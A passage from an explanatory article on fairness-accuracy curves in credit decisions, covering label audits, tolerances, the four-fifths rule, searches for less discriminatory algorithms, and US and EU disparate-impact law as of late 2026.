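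Auditing the labels is the most direct test. In the worked example, the bank could recheck 200 random records from group 0. If 20% were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 14% to 26%, entirely above the 10% at which parity starts to improve accuracy. The bank would have to audit group 1 too, because errors there could also affect whether parity improves accuracy. The auditors shouldn't know anyone's group, or they may repeat the original bias.

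In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), training on corrected CelebA labels for whether a person's mouth is slightly open raised the F1 score by 10.18% compared with training on the original labels. An audit can't correct every label in this way. Most of the CelebA curves above use the label "attractive", which has no correct answer to check against.

Missing outcomes need a different test. Cooper and Abrams give the example of Black Americans whom lenders refused and marked as likely defaulters. Unless the dataset treats refusals as defaults, these people's labels are missing rather than wrong. A bank could lend to a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse and see who repays. The usual correction weights each observed outcome by the inverse of its chance of being observed, but small chances make the result very variable (*Don't Throw it Away!*, 2022). If the bank lends to 2% of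 these people, each borrower counts as 50, so a few defaults can change the estimate a lot.

A second measure of the outcome can also help. Blum and Stangl point to offences that are about equally common in each group but have widely different arrest rates. *ABCFair* (2024) compares fairness methods on a school-performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. Methods trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off when tested on those labels, but their accuracy rose with fairness when tested on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-offs on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, much as the best rule in the worked example looked dominated on the bank's records.

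The second measure is useful only if it comes from a different source. Convictions, for example, are a poor check on arrests, because most convictions require an arrest first.

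## Choosing a tolerance and auditing a model with the curve

A bank can use a finished curve to find how much error a given tolerance adds, how much more the next point of parity would add, and how far its current model falls short of the curve. In the worked example with uniform class probabilities, a tolerance of 10 points gives an error of 29.20%, which is 0.45 points above the minimum. The slope there is 0.06, so closing the gap by one more point adds about 0.06 points of error.

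Now suppose the bank's current model has an error of 29.5% and a gap of 15 points. The curve's error at that gap is 28.95%, so the model's error is 0.55 points higher than it needs to be. At an error of 29.5%, the curve's gap is only 5.6 points, so the bank could instead close more than half of the gap without increasing the error. The second shortfall looks much larger because the curve is nearly flat in this region, so an audit should report both.

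Taufiq and colleagues audit a model by comparing its gap with their confidence limits for the curve. They call a gap between the limits "permissible", but this only means that the model may be as fair as its accuracy allows. The bank's unconstrained rule would pass despite its gap of 25 points, because it lies exactly on the curve.

### Why a bend does not settle the choice

The point where the curve bends, or where it comes closest to the ideal corner of zero gap and minimum error, is an unreliable choice of tolerance because it depends on how the bank scales the axes. If both axes use percentage points, the worked example's curve comes closest to the corner at a gap of about 0.1 points. If the bank stretches the axes so that the curve fills a square, the closest point moves to a gap of about 10 points.

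A bend shows where accuracy starts to fall quickly as parity increases, but it also doesn't show how much parity is worth. For the bank that knows who will repay, the curve is a straight line, so it has no bend.

The bank can instead fix a tolerance, an accuracy budget or an exchange rate between error and parity. The three rules below all pick the same point in the worked example, but they give very different results for the bank that knows who will repay:

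| Rule | Worked example | Bank that knows who will repay |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of at most 5 points | Gap 5, cost 0.8 points | Gap 5, cost 7.5 points |
| Loss of at most 0.8 points of accuracy | Gap 5, cost 0.8 points | Gap 18.4, cost 0.8 points |
| At most 0.08 points of error per point of gap | Gap 5, cost 0.8 points | Gap 20, no cost |

A tolerance limits the gap between the groups' approval rates but not the number of additional errors, while a budget limits the errors but not the gap. To set an exchange rate, the bank must decide how many more errors it would accept for a given reduction in the gap. With 10,000 applicants in two equal groups, a rate of 0.08 means accepting up to 8 more wrong decisions to move 25 approvals from one group to the other. If the bank sells several loan products, using the same rate for all of them gives the fewest errors for a given total of their gaps, but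 one product's gap may not shrink at all, as in the last row.

### One tolerance for every dataset

Taufiq and colleagues argue against a uniform tolerance. They compare a community where crime rates are the same in every racial group with one where historical factors have raised the rate in one group. A 10-point limit would reduce accuracy much more in the second community. A uniform limit can also be too loose where parity can be achieved with little loss of accuracy.

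However, a firm's curve depends on features and labels that the firm chose. If each firm could set its tolerance from its own curve, one with uninformative features or biased labels could use them to justify a large gap. A uniform limit is also easier to check, because measuring the parity gap doesn't require outcome data. Lenders also complain about the lack of a common standard. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews about how American lenders test for discrimination, quotes participants who said regulators had never given them a definite metric.

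A uniform limit works better as a trigger for scrutiny than as a verdict. A firm that exceeds it would have to use the curve to show that a smaller gap would reduce accuracy too much. The traditional American approach to indirect discrimination works roughly this way, with the four-fifths rule as a common trigger in employment.

### Converting the four-fifths rule into a point

In the worked example, the unconstrained rule approves 37.5% of group 0 and 62.5% of group 1, a selection ratio of 0.60. To raise the ratio to 0.80 with the fewest errors, the bank sets thresholds of about 0.44 for group 0 and 0.55 for group 1. It then approves 45.1% of group 0 and 56.4% of group 1, and its error rises by 0.38 points, less than a third of the increase under exact parity.

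The two thresholds move by different amounts even though the groups are the same size. If s₀ and s₁ are the selection rates, the rule requires

s₀ − 0.8 s₁ ≥ 0

Raising s₀ by one point adds 1 to the left side, while lowering s₁ by one point adds 0.8. The best thresholds are therefore 0.5 − t and 0.5 + 0.8t, and the ratio reaches 0.80 at t = 0.061. Under a limit on the difference, both changes have equal weight, so the two thresholds move by the same amount.

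The four-fifths solution has a gap of 11.3 points. If the bank limited the gap to 11.3 points instead, its error would be 0.005 points lower, but the ratio would be 0.797 and the bank would narrowly fail the four-fifths rule.

The two measures disagree much more when selection rates are very high or very low, as in the earlier example of 5% and 1%. A bank that approves 95% of one group and 80% of the other passes the four-fifths rule, although it refuses the second group four times as often.

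### Less discriminatory alternatives

Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In a typical claim, the plaintiff first shows that the practice disadvantages a protected group, and the defendant then shows that it serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need with a smaller disparity.

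If accuracy represents the business need and the parity gap measures the disparity, this last step is to determine whether another model dominates the defendant's. Liu and colleagues' test is stricter because it requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately.

Whether a model has a less discriminatory alternative depends on how much accuracy the alternative may lose. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) found that agencies disagreed on this. The housing department rejected a requirement that alternatives be "equally effective", while guidance on credit used that phrase in one place and "approximately equally effective" in another. In the worked example, the unconstrained rule has no equally accurate alternative, but if the alternative may be one point less accurate, the gap can fall from 25 points to 2.6. Some participants in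 *The Fair Lending Model* described a search that builds thousands of models and picks the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the original's.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that searches all linear classifiers for the one with the smallest disparity, among those whose false-negative and false-positive rates are no higher than the original model's. This requirement is stricter than equal accuracy, which would allow more of one kind of error in exchange for less of the other, and that exchange can lose the lender money. The paper measures disparity as the difference in false-negative rates between groups, so its audits concern equal opportunity, not statistical parity.

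The 18 audits covered three datasets, two kinds of original model and three lending conditions. The method found a smaller disparity in all 18 on the audit data, and in 14 it proved that no linear model could do better. On new test data, the disparity was still smaller in 15. In one audit of FICO credit records, the disparity fell from 10.2 points to 2.3.

However, only 2 of the 18 alternatives had both error rates as low as the original's on the test data, according to the published figures. In one audit on German Credit, the false-positive rate rose from 34.4% with the original model to 62.3% with the alternative. A lender using the alternative would have approved many more people who default, so that model would hardly meet the same business need.

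*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that guards against this problem. The analyst uses half of the data to find a candidate algorithm and the other half to test whether it is both fairer and more accurate for each group than the current one. The analyst repeats this over several random splits and reports the median p-value, which must be below 0.025 for a test at the 5% level. If only one split were required, an analyst could keep trying new splits until one gave the desired answer. If the attempts were independent, 14 of them would produce at least one false positive about half the time.

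The test was applied to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol the highest-risk 3% of patients in a care programme. The data covered 48,784 patients, 5,582 of them Black. Accuracy was the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected patients in each group, and unfairness was the difference between those averages. In the first split, the hospital's algorithm selected Black patients with 6.33 illnesses on average and white patients with 5.14. For the alternative algorithm, the averages were 7.44 for Black patients and 7.35 for white patients. The median p-value over seven splits was 0.0001, and the data supported a reduction in unfairness of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy.

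The hospital's algorithm predicted health costs, while the alternative predicted illness. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by costs instead, they could no longer establish that an improvement was possible. The result therefore depends on which outcome the hospital ought to predict, and the curve cannot determine that. The test can also show that an improvement exists but not that none does, since the search may have been too weak to find one.

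In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show that measured performance alone can't prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. For example, a rule that approves every new applicant, but only those past applicants who repaid, has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, yet it is useless. They propose that courts ask whether an alternative can reasonably be projected to do as well on future applicants. Otherwise, a plaintiff who has seen data from after the model's launch could choose a better-performing alternative that the firm had no way to identify.

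They also derive an accuracy limit above which any model must be more accurate than every zero-gap alternative, and conclude that firms can rarely defend a disparity by saying that a trade-off is inevitable. This conclusion goes too far because the limit, like the model-agnostic bound of Kim and colleagues, does not depend on what the features can predict. In the worked example, the unconstrained rule's accuracy is well below the limit, yet no rule based on the bank's features can match that accuracy at exact parity.

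They also show that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is a weak defence for a firm, since they show that it can efficiently get very close when it knows the population's probabilities. The difficulty comes from having to treat identical applicants alike, and it disappears if the firm may use a lottery.

In experiments, they retrained ordinary models up to 100 times, on resampled data or with new random seeds, and kept the version with the smallest gap. On Adult, this reduced the gap on new data by 0.6 to 4.5 points compared with the average version. For random forests, the firm's utility also rose slightly. On German Credit, the search produced no statistically significant reduction.

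The selected model often wasn't the fairest on new data. With 100 candidates, it was the fairest in 30% to 73% of the searches on Adult and in less than 2% of those on German Credit. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this.

### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies in the United States have largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine, but it survives in some federal statutes and state laws. Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 told agencies to remove the doctrine from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

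In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer-law group NCLC, the amendment deletes an "effects test" dating from 1977, and the bureau now holds that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact. NCLC represents plaintiffs who sued over the change on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August, according to Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

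The change doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). State laws also remain in force. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September to block it. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026).

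Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still prohibits unjustified disparate impact in employment, and private individuals can sue under it. But on June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) interpretation of this provision unconstitutional. The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. Former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has long treated the provision as enforceable, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The EEOC projected that it would issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027, but it had not yet done so when the National Law Review described its agenda.

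These laws also prohibit disparate treatment, which includes basing a decision on race or sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. An American lender or employer therefore usually can't adopt the group-specific thresholds that produce the attribute-aware curve, so it should compare its model with the attribute-blind curve, which can be much higher.

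European Union law prohibits indirect discrimination through several directives, including the Racial Equality Directive of 2000. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of one group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. The directives set no numerical limit like four fifths. The curve is most relevant to necessity, because it can show whether a rule with a smaller gap would serve the aim equally well. But EU data-protection law restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, so a European bank may find it hard to measure its gap by race.
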